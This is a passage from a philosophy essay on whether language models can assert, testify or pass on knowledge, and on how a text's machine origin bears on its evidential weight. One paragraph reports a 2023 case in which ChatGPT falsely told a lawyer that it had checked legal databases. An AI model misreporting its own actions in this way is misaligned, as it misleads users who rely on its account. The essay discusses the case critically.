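Almotahari gives a more ambitious argument. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts from Grice's idea that conversation is a joint project. A cooperative speaker has what Almotahari calls *discursive respect*: she is disposed to give the other person's goal in the conversation its proper weight and to act accordingly. His argument runs as follows:

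1. Being a cooperative speaker requires discursive respect.
2. Current models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they cannot be cooperative speakers.
4. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. Therefore, current models cannot assert.

Most of the argument supports the second step. Almotahari argues that someone who receives discursive respect in a joint project ought to return it, because failing to do so is freeloading. The official would owe an engineer an explanation if she walked away while he was in the middle of a sentence, but she would owe the model nothing if she closed the browser tab while it was still writing. Almotahari concludes that the model cannot have shown her anything like respect.

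The example is persuasive, but there may be another reason she owes the model nothing. Almotahari suggests that we owe discursive respect only to beings that disrespect can harm. A model that can't be harmed might still be reliably disposed to serve the official's goal. It would then do its part, and she would owe it nothing. He would reply that such a disposition is not discursive respect, since creating an obligation is part of what respect is. But then the conclusion depends heavily on how he defines respect. He also uses "assertion" in a deliberately narrow sense, and he allows that models may pass on knowledge in some other way, perhaps as animal signals do.

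Almotahari then uses the conclusion to raise a doubt about whether models understand English. A chess player who understands winning uses the idea to choose her moves, not just to sort final positions into wins and losses. Likewise, someone who understands what it is for an English sentence to be true must know how to use truth to guide her assertions. A violinist with an injured hand can know how to play without being able to, but Almotahari thinks that models are unable because they lack something, not because something like an injury gets in the way. If models don't know what it is for a sentence to be true, it is hard to see how they could know what the sentence means.

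His comparison with chess also suggests an answer. A chess program chooses its moves to win, but it doesn't respect its opponent. A model might similarly choose its sentences for their truth without respecting its reader. Almotahari says that guiding assertions by truth is itself a way of getting things right for the listener, and so of showing respect, but the chess program gives a reason to doubt that doing so must involve respect.

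### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." Both halves could be true, since people forget where they have been. The usual explanation of *Moore's paradox* is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, and the second half of Moore's sentence denies that belief.

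A commitment store alone doesn't explain why it is absurd to assert "*p*, but I don't believe *p*", because the two halves are consistent and both can go into the speaker's store. If we added a rule that whoever asserts *p* is also committed to "I believe *p*", the store would contain a contradiction, and anyone reading the store could find it without knowing what the speaker believed. So even if ordinary assertion has a built-in connection with belief, a public record can capture that connection.

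In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models treat Moorean sentences as absurd. They gave each of 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", three endings: a Moorean one ("but I don't believe that"), an ordinary one ("but that's okay") and a contradictory one ("but it isn't"). Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families judged whether each sentence made sense as a sincere statement by an imaginary speaker. Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least, as people had in an earlier study. Rewording the Moorean sentences didn't make any family of models accept them more often.

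Zheng and colleagues then changed the situation so that a teacher asks each student to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads, "The side gate is closed," and adds, "but I don't believe that." This makes sense because she is reading the first half aloud, not asserting it. The change raised the models' acceptance of the Moorean sentence by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and 40 when they didn't. It raised their acceptance of the ordinary sentence by only 6 and 15 points. Most of the models were therefore responding to whether Robin was asserting the sentence, not just to its wording.

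The other half of the study asked where these judgments come from. One theory is that a listener works backwards from an idea of what speakers do:

*L*(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) × *S*(*u* | *s*)

Here *S*(*u* | *s*) is how likely a speaker in situation *s* is to say *u*, *P*(*s*) is how likely *s* was before the listener heard *u*, and *L*(*s* | *u*) is how likely the listener should think *s* is after hearing *u*. If a speaker would never say *u* in some situation, *S* is zero, so *L* should be zero too.

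The researchers asked each model, in separate prompts, what Robin would say in each of 12 situations and which situations she might be in if she had said a given sentence. In one situation, the evidence supports a claim but Robin believes the opposite, like a visitor who has seen the safety tests for a glass skywalk but is sure the glass will give way. Most of the models judged that Robin would deny the claim in this situation and would not say the Moorean sentence. But when told that she had said the Moorean sentence, they treated the same situation as a possible explanation. With reasoning turned on, the models accepted as possible explanations between 27% and 58% of the situations they had ruled out when asked what Robin would say, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, they accepted between 2% and 34%.

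Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences, rather than working it out from what an assertion requires of a speaker. The reasoning traces of Haiku and the Qwen models mention Moore by name more than 89% of the time, which supports this conclusion, though the researchers caution that a trace may not match the computation behind an answer.

The mismatch between speaker and listener could also have a reasonable explanation. A listener has to explain a very odd sentence somehow, and it's a fairly good explanation that the speaker is a visitor who is frightened on a safe skywalk, even if nobody would have predicted her words. In this part of the study, Zheng and colleagues compared the models only with themselves, so it isn't clear that people would be more consistent. All the questions were also about Robin, so the answers don't show what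 the models' own sentences commit them to, or whether the models believe those sentences.

Chatbots sometimes come close to saying Moore's sentence, for instance when they give a firm recommendation and add that, as language models, they have no beliefs. If the model told the official that the girders were cracked but that it had no beliefs about girders, she could take the disclaimer as a warning not to read the claim about the cracks as an expression of belief. She could still enter that claim in the model's column and ask for the inspection report.

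### Who has to answer?

Defining commitment as a public obligation creates a difficulty for models, because an obligation normally belongs to somebody. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that statements, promises and orders always create commitments and entitlements between particular people. If an engineer tells the official that nobody has repaired the girders, he owes it to her to back this up, and she is entitled to ask him to. If a chatbot tells her the same thing, somebody seems to owe her an answer, but it isn't clear who.

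The commitment may belong to a person for whom the chatbot speaks. Philip Nickel compares talking machines to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She does the talking, but her father is responsible for the request. This explanation works well for some machines. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines, and the department implicitly endorses what the system writes.

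Williams and Bayne point out that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no such principal. Nobody at the company that built the model has considered whether the town should close its bridge. Williams and Bayne also repeat a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out a script only passes on another person's assertion, and comparing a chatbot to such a person makes it seem too simple. A representative who decides what to say on someone else's behalf makes her own assertions about that person's views, so she needs all the abilities that the idea of a proxy was supposed to make unnecessary.

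Löhr agrees that proxies can't close the gap, and he thinks responsibility is best attributed to the chatbot itself. He concludes that either chatbots don't really speak, and we are badly mistaken about what they produce, or we have to broaden our idea of responsibility to cover them.

The dilemma is much less pressing for someone who only wants to assess an argument. To keep a commitment store, the official needs a text and a rule for adding and removing claims. When she writes (P3) in the model's column, she can mean that anyone who presents the text as true must defend (P3), and that the text loses a premise if the defence fails. She can mean this without implying that the model has any obligation to her, just as a mathematician can list the unproved steps in an anonymous manuscript.

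To be held responsible for a claim, a speaker must be able to explain or correct it and must face some consequence for failing to do so. Butlin and Viebahn's requirement that the speaker have interests is much more plausible as a condition for responsibility than for making claims, because there is little point in blaming something that loses nothing by being wrong. A developer can retrain a model that makes mistakes, but this is a repair, like recalibrating a thermometer, and doesn't hold the model responsible.

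People can take responsibility for a model's claims, which the model itself may be unable to do. If the council puts a chatbot on its website and tells residents they can rely on what it says about road closures, the council has to answer for those statements. If the deputy sends a resident the model's case for keeping the bridge open and presents it as his own view, the resident can demand that he defend it. If the resident gets the same text from a general-purpose chatbot, there may be nobody who has agreed to defend it, but he still has to decide whether to drive across the bridge.

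## Can a reader gain knowledge from a model that may know nothing?

Suppose the resident asked a general-purpose chatbot whether the bridge was safe, and it gave him the argument for closing it. The town's code is online, so he can look up (P2) in a few minutes. But the council hasn't published the inspection report, so his only source for (P1) is the chatbot.

Once the resident has found the rule in the code, his belief in (P2) no longer depends on the chatbot, but his belief in (P1) still does. On most accounts, knowing something requires believing it, so a chatbot without beliefs doesn't know that the girders are cracked. It is then hard to see how the resident could come to know it from the chatbot.

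### Does knowledge have to come from knowledge?

According to a principle called *counter-closure*, someone who knows a conclusion solely because she competently inferred it from a premise must also know the premise. The name comes from the more familiar closure principle, which goes from knowledge of premises to knowledge of conclusions. Under a parallel principle for testimony, if someone knows a claim solely on a speaker's word, the speaker must know it too. The idea behind both is that inference and testimony can pass knowledge on but can't create it.

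If both principles are true and the chatbot knows nothing, the resident can't know (P1) from its text alone, and he can't know that the code requires closure by inferring it from (P1). Baggio argues in *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems* that both principles are false.

The standard case against counter-closure comes from Ted Warfield. A man with a 7 p.m. meeting looks at his expensive watch, thinks "It is exactly 2:58", and concludes that he isn't late. The time is really 2:57. He doesn't know his premise, because it is false, but he surely knows that he isn't late.

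Other false premises do prevent knowledge. In a case adapted from Keith Lehrer, a student sees his classmate Nogot driving a Ford that Nogot claims to own, and concludes that someone in the class owns a Ford. Nogot doesn't own one, but another classmate, Havit, does, so the student's conclusion is true only by luck.

Baggio explains the difference by asking whether each person would still have a reason for his conclusion after learning of his error. If the man learned that his watch was a minute off, he could still reason from "It is about 2:58". If the student learned that Nogot owned no Ford, he would have no reason to think that anyone in the class owned one.

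The official's argument could go wrong in either way. Suppose the cracks are 30 centimetres long and the code requires closure above 10, but she misreads the report and believes they are 31. She can still know that the code requires closure. But if the report describes another bridge, and this one happens to have cracks that nobody has found, she is in the same position as the student.

A defender of counter-closure can reply that the man already had good reason to believe "It is about 2:58", and that this true premise supports his knowledge. Baggio answers that if the watch had been exactly right, we would say he reasoned from the exact time, and an error in the watch can't change how he reasoned. That seems correct, but Baggio's explanation also requires the true premise to be available. Baggio and the defender agree that a slightly wrong premise doesn't have to matter if the reader's evidence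 supports a corrected one. The resident's only evidence for (P1) is the chatbot's text, so he has much less to fall back on.

### A teacher who rejects what she teaches

Jennifer Lackey's best-known example challenges the principle about testimony. Stella, a creationist schoolteacher, rejects evolution but teaches the theory accurately from reliable sources. Her pupils come to know things about evolution that she doesn't believe and therefore doesn't know.

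One reply is that somebody further back, such as a biologist, did know. This suggests a weaker *first-link* principle, on which knowledge must exist at the start of a chain of testimony but not at every link. If the chatbot's text goes back to an inspector who saw the cracks, the resident may be able to know about them through a program that knows nothing. But if the chatbot made up the inspection, the chain doesn't start with someone who knew.

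Baggio thinks even the weaker principle is too strict. He imagines HealthBot-X, a reliable medical system with no beliefs. Tom has had muscle weakness and pain for over five years, and no doctor can explain them. When his partner enters his symptoms and scans, the system suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare disorder, and recommends an antibody test. The doctors review this reasoning, come to believe it and eventually confirm the diagnosis. Nobody had known the diagnosis before, so the system didn't just relay existing knowledge.

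The example is less clear than Stella's, because the doctors also had a test result. Baggio replies that the doctors gained a basic understanding of Tom's condition from the system before the test. They may have, but a careful doctor would still have treated the diagnosis as a hypothesis. His other example, DeepMind's protein-prediction program AlphaFold, is stronger to the extent that biologists rely on its predictions without checking them in a laboratory.

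Someone could object that Stella and HealthBot-X are only conduits, and that the real sources are the textbooks and the test. Baggio compares them to a laboratory technician who distrusts medicine but interprets test data reliably. Doctors can learn from her report, and it would be odd to say she played no part in what they learned. The comparison is persuasive, but Baggio assumes that HealthBot-X is reliable. His case shows that a source can give people knowledge without believing what it says, but many real chatbots could still be poor sources.

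Baggio also imagines a mathematical genius who presents a correct proof to experts without committing himself to any of it. Unlike in Stella's case, the experts can follow the steps, so they don't have to believe the theorem solely on his word, and the principle about testimony doesn't apply. The resident can likewise check for himself that (P1) and (P2) support (C), but he can't check (P1) by thinking about it.

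### Is the chatbot a witness or an instrument?

*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) identifies three requirements that philosophers commonly set for a witness. She must intend to convey the information, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be a possible object of trust, meaning that she could betray us and not merely fail us. Lackey doesn't require a witness to know what she says, but holds that only persons can testify.

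Elizabeth Fricker calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony". But she thinks that a passenger who discovers the voice is automated still has her basis for believing what she heard. So a source can be worth believing even if it doesn't qualify as a witness.

Álvarez and Espinosa (2024) explain in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA* that theories of testimony also differ on how a speaker's word justifies belief. On the *inheritance* view, the hearer acquires the speaker's own justification, so a chatbot without beliefs seems to have nothing to pass on. On the *assurance* view, the speaker's guarantee justifies the hearer's belief, so a chatbot would have to be able to give its word. *Reductionists* require only that the hearer have independent reasons to think the speaker reliable and no evidence against the claim. The resident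 could meet both conditions without attributing any beliefs to the chatbot.

We ask less of a thermometer than of a person who tells us something. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) applies Ernest Sosa's account of instruments to chatbots. On that account, we can gain knowledge from an instrument only if it is reliable in the situation and we have some basis for assuming so, such as its past results or other people's recommendations. Critics point out that no clock is perfectly accurate. Iizuka replies that people who look at a clock normally believe only that it is *about* 1:55, and an ordinary clock is accurate enough for that.

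Freiman objects that the instrument account was designed for dials and signals, whereas a chatbot produces sentences. He and Boaz Miller earlier used the term *quasi-testimony* for machine outputs that resemble human testimony. Freiman now proposes the category of *AI-testimony* for output that expresses a proposition, that an AI system generates without direct human involvement, and that the user experiences much as she would a person's statement. Responsibility for it falls on the people and institutions behind the system.

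This describes the resident's situation well, but it doesn't help him decide when to believe the chatbot. Freiman's definition says that someone gains knowledge through AI-testimony when these three conditions hold and the claim is true. Read literally, it means the resident could know (P1) through a lucky guess. The definition needs another condition, most obviously reliability.

Álvarez and Espinosa reject the label "quasi-testimony". They regard testimony as a human institution based on social norms, and we don't blame a broken speedometer the way we blame a doctor who misses a common disease. Baggio is more willing to extend the word "testimony" to machines. He argues that we can judge HealthBot-X by its accuracy, just as we can judge a heart by whether it pumps blood reliably, without holding it responsible. But we can judge a thermometer by its accuracy too, so the comparison doesn't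 show that HealthBot-X is more like a witness than an instrument.

Iizuka avoids the dispute by classifying a reader's beliefs according to how the reader treats the output. If the resident takes (P1) at face value, he treats the chatbot as a witness. If he concludes only that there may be an inspection report worth asking for, he is interpreting the output as he would interpret a reading on a dial. He can do either without knowing what the chatbot is.

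### Trusting by default

The philosopher Tyler Burge offers a reason to believe others without first checking their record. He distinguishes justification, which requires a person to be able to cite good reasons for a belief, from *entitlement*, which doesn't, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* explains. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* describes two default entitlements in his account of testimony. A hearer may rely on her understanding of what she hears and on the rationality of its source. Both entitlements can lapse if she has reason for doubt.

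Burge later extended this work to computer-aided proof, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*. Some proofs involve too many cases for a person to check. Burge held that a mathematician can still know the result *a priori*, which means her warrant doesn't depend on evidence from experience, such as how well computers have performed before.

This gives the resident less help than it gives the mathematician. A proof checker such as Lean's kernel has a narrow task with exact rules, whereas (P1) is a report about some girders. Burge treats an intelligible message as some sign of a rational source, but a language model can produce an intelligible sentence about an inspection whether or not one took place. The resident probably also knows that chatbots sometimes invent facts. That gives him a reason for doubt, so he needs more than the default entitlement.

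### Why a chatbot is hard to judge

People have ways of assessing unfamiliar sources, but Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that chatbots frustrate five of the most common.

- **Authority.** We can prefer an established source to a disreputable one. Magnus thinks that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has a model of discourse but no independent model of the world.
- **Style.** Someone who writes like a physicist has probably learned some physics. A model trained on physicists' writing can imitate the style without getting the physics right.
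- **Content.** We can dismiss a claim that is obviously wrong. ChatGPT attributed the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" to James, Popper and Lewis, which anyone can reject after reading the name. But a plausible claim may be a mere guess, and the chatbot doesn't reliably mark its guesses.
- **Calibration.** We can test a source on what we already know and then trust it on the rest. ChatGPT could explain the well-known argument from inductive risk and then go badly wrong about this closely related thesis, which only a handful of papers mention by that name.
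- **Sampling.** We can compare several sources. Consulting several chatbots is little better than consulting one, Magnus says, and someone who also consults traditional sources may not need the chatbot.

His case against authority is the most doubtful, because it rests on a strong claim about what goes on inside models, and some experiments on their internal representations count against that claim. Magnus discusses a model trained on records of the board game Othello that developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that a chatbot's training text also includes everything else people write about Othello, which can mislead it. This is a reason to expect errors, but it doesn't show that the chatbot represents only words.

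His examples are also from 2023. That year a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court cases invented by ChatGPT. Its replies to one of them included a false claim that it had checked legal databases, which it had no means of doing. Many current chatbots can search for documents and link to them. A linked document may not support the claim, but the reader can open it and check. The ability to search also answers Magnus's question about why anyone would consult a chatbot alongside other sources, since the chatbot may find a source the reader would have missed.

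Calibration remains a serious problem for (P1). The resident may find that the chatbot is right about the bridge's age, length and builder, which are all on the council's website. But he can infer little from this about whether it is right about an inspection report that nobody has published. Magnus doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots can never deserve trust, and he allows that there may be other methods.

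### Measuring reliability without asking about belief

The official could also test the chatbot on 200 bridges whose inspection reports she has. She would ask about each bridge in the same words and count the answers that match the reports. She could do this without knowing whether the chatbot believes its answers, just as she could check a thermometer's readings against those of a better one.

Even a mediocre source can be useful to a reader who is good at rejecting its mistakes. Iizuka illustrates this with a simple model. Let *a* be the probability that a chatbot's claim is true, and *b* the probability that the reader judges it correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a claim the reader accepts is true is

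*ab* / [*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)].

If *a* is 60% and *b* is 90%, the result is 0.54/0.58, or about 93%.

The result depends heavily on the 90%. If the reader does no better than a coin toss, *b* is 50% and the result falls to 60%, the chatbot's own reliability. Fluent prose may also make false claims harder to recognise than true ones. If the reader accepts 90% of the true claims but also half of the false ones, the result is 0.54/0.74, or about 73%. Iizuka accepts that nobody yet knows how well people filter what chatbots write. The resident may be quite good at rejecting absurd claims about bridges, but he has no way to tell a real report of cracks from an invented one.

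Magnus doubts that a single figure for a chatbot's reliability makes sense, because accuracy varies with the topic, the wording and the version. The official's test partly meets this objection, since it covers one task, one wording and one version. But she could only test the chatbot on bridges whose reports she had. If it found most of those reports online, a high score would be weak evidence that it is right about a bridge whose report is in a locked cabinet.

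She needs evidence that the chatbot is reliable on questions like this one, or a way to trace (P1) back to the inspection. She doesn't need a full explanation of how the chatbot works. Magnus points out that he could know every detail of the algorithm and training data and still be unable to say how likely an answer was to be true. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that requiring full transparency before trusting an opaque AI system may be too demanding, because even entirely human science involves some uncertainty about its conclusions.

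### How a guess can become a finding

Tracing a claim is harder when it has passed through several programs. Suppose the council runs its own assistant, in which one language model writes the answers and can call other programs, known as *tools*. One tool looks up inspection reports in a database. Another, named "risk expert", is a second language model. The first model sends it a question about the bridge. Without an inspection report to draw on, the second model answers with a guess that the girders are probably cracked. The software stores this guess in the same form as a database record, and the first model treats it as a finding.

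*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) calls this *semantic laundering*. A poorly supported claim is treated as better supported after it crosses a trusted boundary between programs, although nobody has added an observation or a validated inference. An investigator who asked why the assistant warned residents would learn that the expert tool had reported cracks. If she then asked what observations the tool had used, she would find that it had used none and had relied only on patterns in a model's weights.

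Romanchuk and Bondar trace the problem to software that grades claims by the channel through which they arrive, so that anything from a tool counts as strong evidence. They propose labelling each tool by what it does:

- An *observer*, such as a sensor or a database query, reports on the world.
- A *computation*, such as sorting or filtering, derives results from existing observations by fixed rules.
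- A *generator*, such as a language model, produces new claims, which the software should never store as observations.

Romanchuk and Bondar also present a theorem that circular support is inevitable if a system treats its own claims and its tools' outputs as the same kind of thing, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets generated claims affect the standing of other claims. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions. The theorem shows how such a system can end up supporting its own guesses, but not how often this happens in practice, and they offer no experiments.

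They go too far when they say a better model can't help. Their rules treat every generated claim as weak, however accurate the generator. But if the "risk expert" had been right about 190 of 200 similar bridges, that record would be a set of observations, and the expert's next answer would be real evidence about the girders. That answer still wouldn't be an inspection, and the software shouldn't store it as one. Another model's approval would add little if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

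A record of sources would solve much of this problem. For (P1), it should list the inspector, the date, the bridge's number and the document, and show whether each later program copied, calculated or generated the claim. The software that fetches the document should write these entries, because a model asked for its sources can invent them, as the lawyers discovered. If a clerk put the wrong bridge's name on the report, a database query would return that error and the record wouldn't correct it, but the official could use the record to find the document and compare it with the bridge.

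With such a record, the resident can see whether his information goes back to somebody who looked at the girders. If the only entry for (P1) is "generated by risk expert", he has no evidence that anyone inspected them, and he should call the council before relying on (P1).

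## Should an argument's origin change how much weight it gets?

The resident has to care where (P1) came from, because he can't check it. The official has compared (P1) with the inspection report and (P2) with the code, so it is less obvious why she should care who or what wrote the argument.

### The case for ignoring the source

The AI researcher and essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that an argument's origin mostly shouldn't change how much weight it gets. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and an equally surprising one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent. With nothing else to go on, Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. Then both present full technical cases, which are equally good and have references that check out. Yudkowsky thinks Barry now has at best a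 minor advantage.

His explanation is that evidence connects an expert's opinion with the truth. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments move the expert. Write *T* for the claim's being true, *A* for the argument and *E* for the expert's opinion. If *T* affects *E* only through *A*, then

*P*(*T* | *A*, *E*) = *P*(*T*) *P*(*A* | *T*) *P*(*E* | *A*) / [*P*(*A*) *P*(*E* | *A*)] = *P*(*T* | *A*).

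The factor *P*(*E* | *A*) cancels, so someone who already knows the argument learns nothing more from the opinion. Statisticians say that *A* *screens off* *E* from *T*. Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. Once they know the sprinkler is on, they should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know it is night.

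The same reasoning applies to a model's beliefs. If a model believed the bridge should close, and its only reasons were the cracks and the code, the official would learn nothing about the bridge by discovering that belief.

The result depends partly on the assumption that the argument contains everything that convinced the expert. A commenter, Robin, objected that people's stated arguments are often a small fraction of what convinced them, and Yudkowsky agreed. He also concedes in the essay that we can never eliminate authority completely, because a good authority is more likely to know of any counter-evidence.

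The other assumption is that the reader can assess the argument fully. Yudkowsky says a technical case is just "impressive noises" to a reader who can't follow it. On global warming, he says, so many observations matter that people who check the evidence themselves will do worse than people who choose an authority. But he thinks people generally defer too much when they can partly assess an argument. A commenter replied in 2024 that many people now defer too little. One flaw can ruin an argument, a partial check may miss it, and listeners often overrate their ability to follow the details. The commenter seems right about the danger of relying on a partial check, which is greatest for long arguments in unfamiliar fields. The bridge argument is short, and the official can follow every step.

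### How an instruction changes the evidence

In Yudkowsky's diagram, only the truth affects which arguments the reader sees. When a model writes the argument, the user's instruction also affects what the reader sees. The deputy's instruction to defend the open bridge is not evidence about the girders by itself, but it becomes relevant once we have the text. Yudkowsky describes a similar effect with dice. A six on one die is no evidence about the other die, but if we also know that the two add up to seven, the other must be a one.

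Suppose the official thinks closing the bridge is as likely to be right as wrong. She asks a model to look into the question, without hinting at an answer, and it returns a convincing case for closing. Suppose also that the model would find a convincing case with probability 0.9 if closing is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. (These figures, and all the other probabilities about the bridge below, are invented.) By Bayes' theorem, the probability that closing is right rises to

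0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

Now suppose a colleague had told the model to defend closing. A fluent model might succeed with probability 0.9 if closing is right and 0.8 if it is wrong. The probability then rises only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

The official could be reading the same text both times. These figures apply if all she knows is that the text convinced her. Once she has checked the report and the code, she has better evidence than her own reaction.

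In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky imagines box owners bidding to hire someone who will argue that the winner's box contains a diamond. The arguer's written conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. But dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that it is usually harder to make a convincing case for something false. A convincing case from a hired arguer is therefore still some evidence for its conclusion, which is why the official's estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.53.

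An unconvincing case can even count against its conclusion. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* models arguments as points scattered around an average. If a speaker shows us only his best argument, and it is weak, we should lower our estimate of the rest. The deputy's text for keeping the bridge open never disputes the cracks. If the model had the inspection report and was looking for the strongest case, this suggests it could find nothing wrong with the report. If it had no information about the cracks, the omission is not evidence that the report is sound.

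How much a selected fact is worth depends on how the speaker selected it. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky describes a coin that is equally likely to favour heads by two to one or tails by two to one. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says that the probability of a bias towards heads could now be almost anything. We can work it out for three kinds of speaker:

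- A speaker who had decided in advance to report those three flips, whatever they were, gives strong evidence. The probability of a bias towards heads is 8/9, or about 0.89.
- A speaker who reports every head has revealed that the other seven flips were tails. The probability is 1/17, or about 0.06.
- A speaker who wants us to believe in a bias towards heads will name three heads whenever he has at least three. The probability is only about 0.59, because even a coin that favours tails gives him enough heads about 70% of the time.

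All three speakers are telling the truth. So the official can confirm everything in a one-sided text and still overestimate what it shows.

Selection gets worse when someone can try repeatedly. Suppose a flawed argument fools a given reader one time in ten. If the deputy generates 20 such arguments, the chance that at least one would fool her is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

This assumes the tries are independent. Drafts from one model tend to resemble one another, so the true figure would probably be lower. But the deputy could test the drafts on colleagues and send only the most successful one, and the reader would have no sign that the others existed. A resident makes the same kind of selection when he keeps asking a chatbot to try again until he likes the answer.

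### Which arguments survive selection?

A valid argument is just as good after any amount of selection. If the girders have long cracks and the code requires closing any bridge with such cracks, then the code requires closing this bridge, whether or not the model was following an instruction or had produced a thousand bad drafts first. No omitted fact can make the conclusion false while the premises are true. This is why mathematicians can let a model try thousands of proofs and keep the one that Lean's kernel accepts.

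A flawed argument selected from many can still get past a reader's checks. A reader who accepts one flawed argument in ten will eventually accept one if she sees enough of them, whereas a proof checker makes such mistakes far less often. She also has to check the premises, not just find them plausible, because a model that chooses the most plausible-sounding premises from a hundred candidates is likely to choose some that sound more plausible than they are.

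A defeasible argument can mislead a reader who has made no mistake. If a crew welded the girders last week, the town doesn't need to close the bridge, but (P1) and (P2) can still pass every check.

Here the instruction makes a measurable difference. Suppose that 20% of bridges with a report like this one have since had a complete repair. A model with access to the repair log, working without an instruction to take a side, would mention a repair nine times out of ten. If it mentions none, the probability of a repair falls to

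(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02.

If someone has told the model to argue for closing, and it leaves out anything that weakens that case, it would not mention a repair even if there had been one. Its silence is therefore uninformative, and the probability of a repair stays at 0.20. The cracks and the code support closing equally in both cases, but the official has much more reason to call the maintenance crew in the second case.

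Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. Someone who already knows a debate well probably knows the best arguments for her own side, so an opponent's one-sided case gives her no reason to infer that there is further evidence in her favour. Someone hearing about the bridge for the first time, and from only one side, does have reason to suspect that something is missing.

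### Should journals reject philosophy written by AI?

Origin may also help a reader decide which arguments to assess. In July 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gave this as a reason for philosophy journals to reject AI-written papers, and for not wanting AI-written emails about philosophy. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes his argument at length. He agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but readers have limited time, and limited understanding of subjects even slightly outside their own, so they need evidence about how good the evidence is. An expert's authorship is a reason to take a text seriously, and Schwitzgebel thinks this would hold even if a model had produced the same words.

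Schwitzgebel adds that the words would not really be the same. Experts choose words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of, and he thinks experts "think differently and better" than language models. Having an expert approve a model's draft doesn't fully make up for this, because it is easy to accept an approximate word that one would never have chosen. He doesn't reject every use of language models in philosophical writing.

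In the replies, Dale Miller agrees that human authorship is useful evidence about a random unpublished paper. But he thinks publication in the journal *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that the author's humanity matters much less. A commenter called Grumpy Logician answers that published papers vary widely, even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic more deeply than any referee. Miller accepts this for a philosopher whose work he respects, but he is less sure he should prefer a paper by a human he knows nothing about to one by an AI.

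Miller's reply seems right, and it weakens the case for a rule at journals. Schwitzgebel compares models with experts, but journals also receive papers from people who are not very good at philosophy. A journal's referees can read a paper before deciding, so they depend less on clues about its author than someone deciding which emails to open does. They still depend on those clues somewhat, because they may not know the literature well enough to notice what a paper leaves out.

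Eli Alshanetsky accepts that an expert's choice of words is valuable, but objects that nobody can publicly verify human authorship. Journals would have to rely on authors' promises and editors' hunches, so editors would need to already trust the authors, which would undermine anonymous review. Jessie Ewesmont replies that editors can reject clear cases of AI authorship and otherwise give authors the benefit of the doubt.

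Patrick Lin defends a practical version of the rule. He has too much to read, and people with AI can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them. Skipping AI-assisted posts is one reasonable way to reduce his reading, even though some of them may be good. Matthew Braham asks whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, would be worth reading if an AI had found it. It clearly would, but mathematicians have ways to check a proof that philosophers lack for most of their arguments. Schwitzgebel's reason is strongest where checking is slow and uncertain. The official has already read and checked a three-sentence argument, so she has little use for a rule about what to read.

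### Can we separate a text from the thought behind it?

TsviBT (2025) makes a broader objection in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a post on the forum LessWrong, arguing that "text does not screen off thought". On this view, if two people think in different ways but publish identical texts, the difference in their thinking still matters to the reader, because how we should interpret a text and deal with its publisher depends on the process that produced it.

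The post argues that someone who asserts a claim stakes some reputation on it, so others can track how reliable she is on each subject. They can also ask her for examples, possibilities she rejected and what still confuses her, and watch her view change as she learns more. TsviBT adds that people who don't know much about a subject usually admit it, while models often give a smooth but misleading summary. The post concludes that nobody should share a model's text as if a person had written it. This would hold even if models turned out to have minds, since the text still wouldn't be the testimony of the person who shared it.

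One reply compares two imaginary posts. The first gives a 2,000-digit counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, the claim that if we start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, we eventually reach 1. The second collects accounts of human rights abuses from interviews with Vietnam War veterans. If a model wrote both posts, the number would be just as valuable, provided anyone could easily verify it. The accounts would be worthless, even if no reader could tell that the model had made them up.

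For the resident, (P2) is like the number and (P1) is like the war stories.

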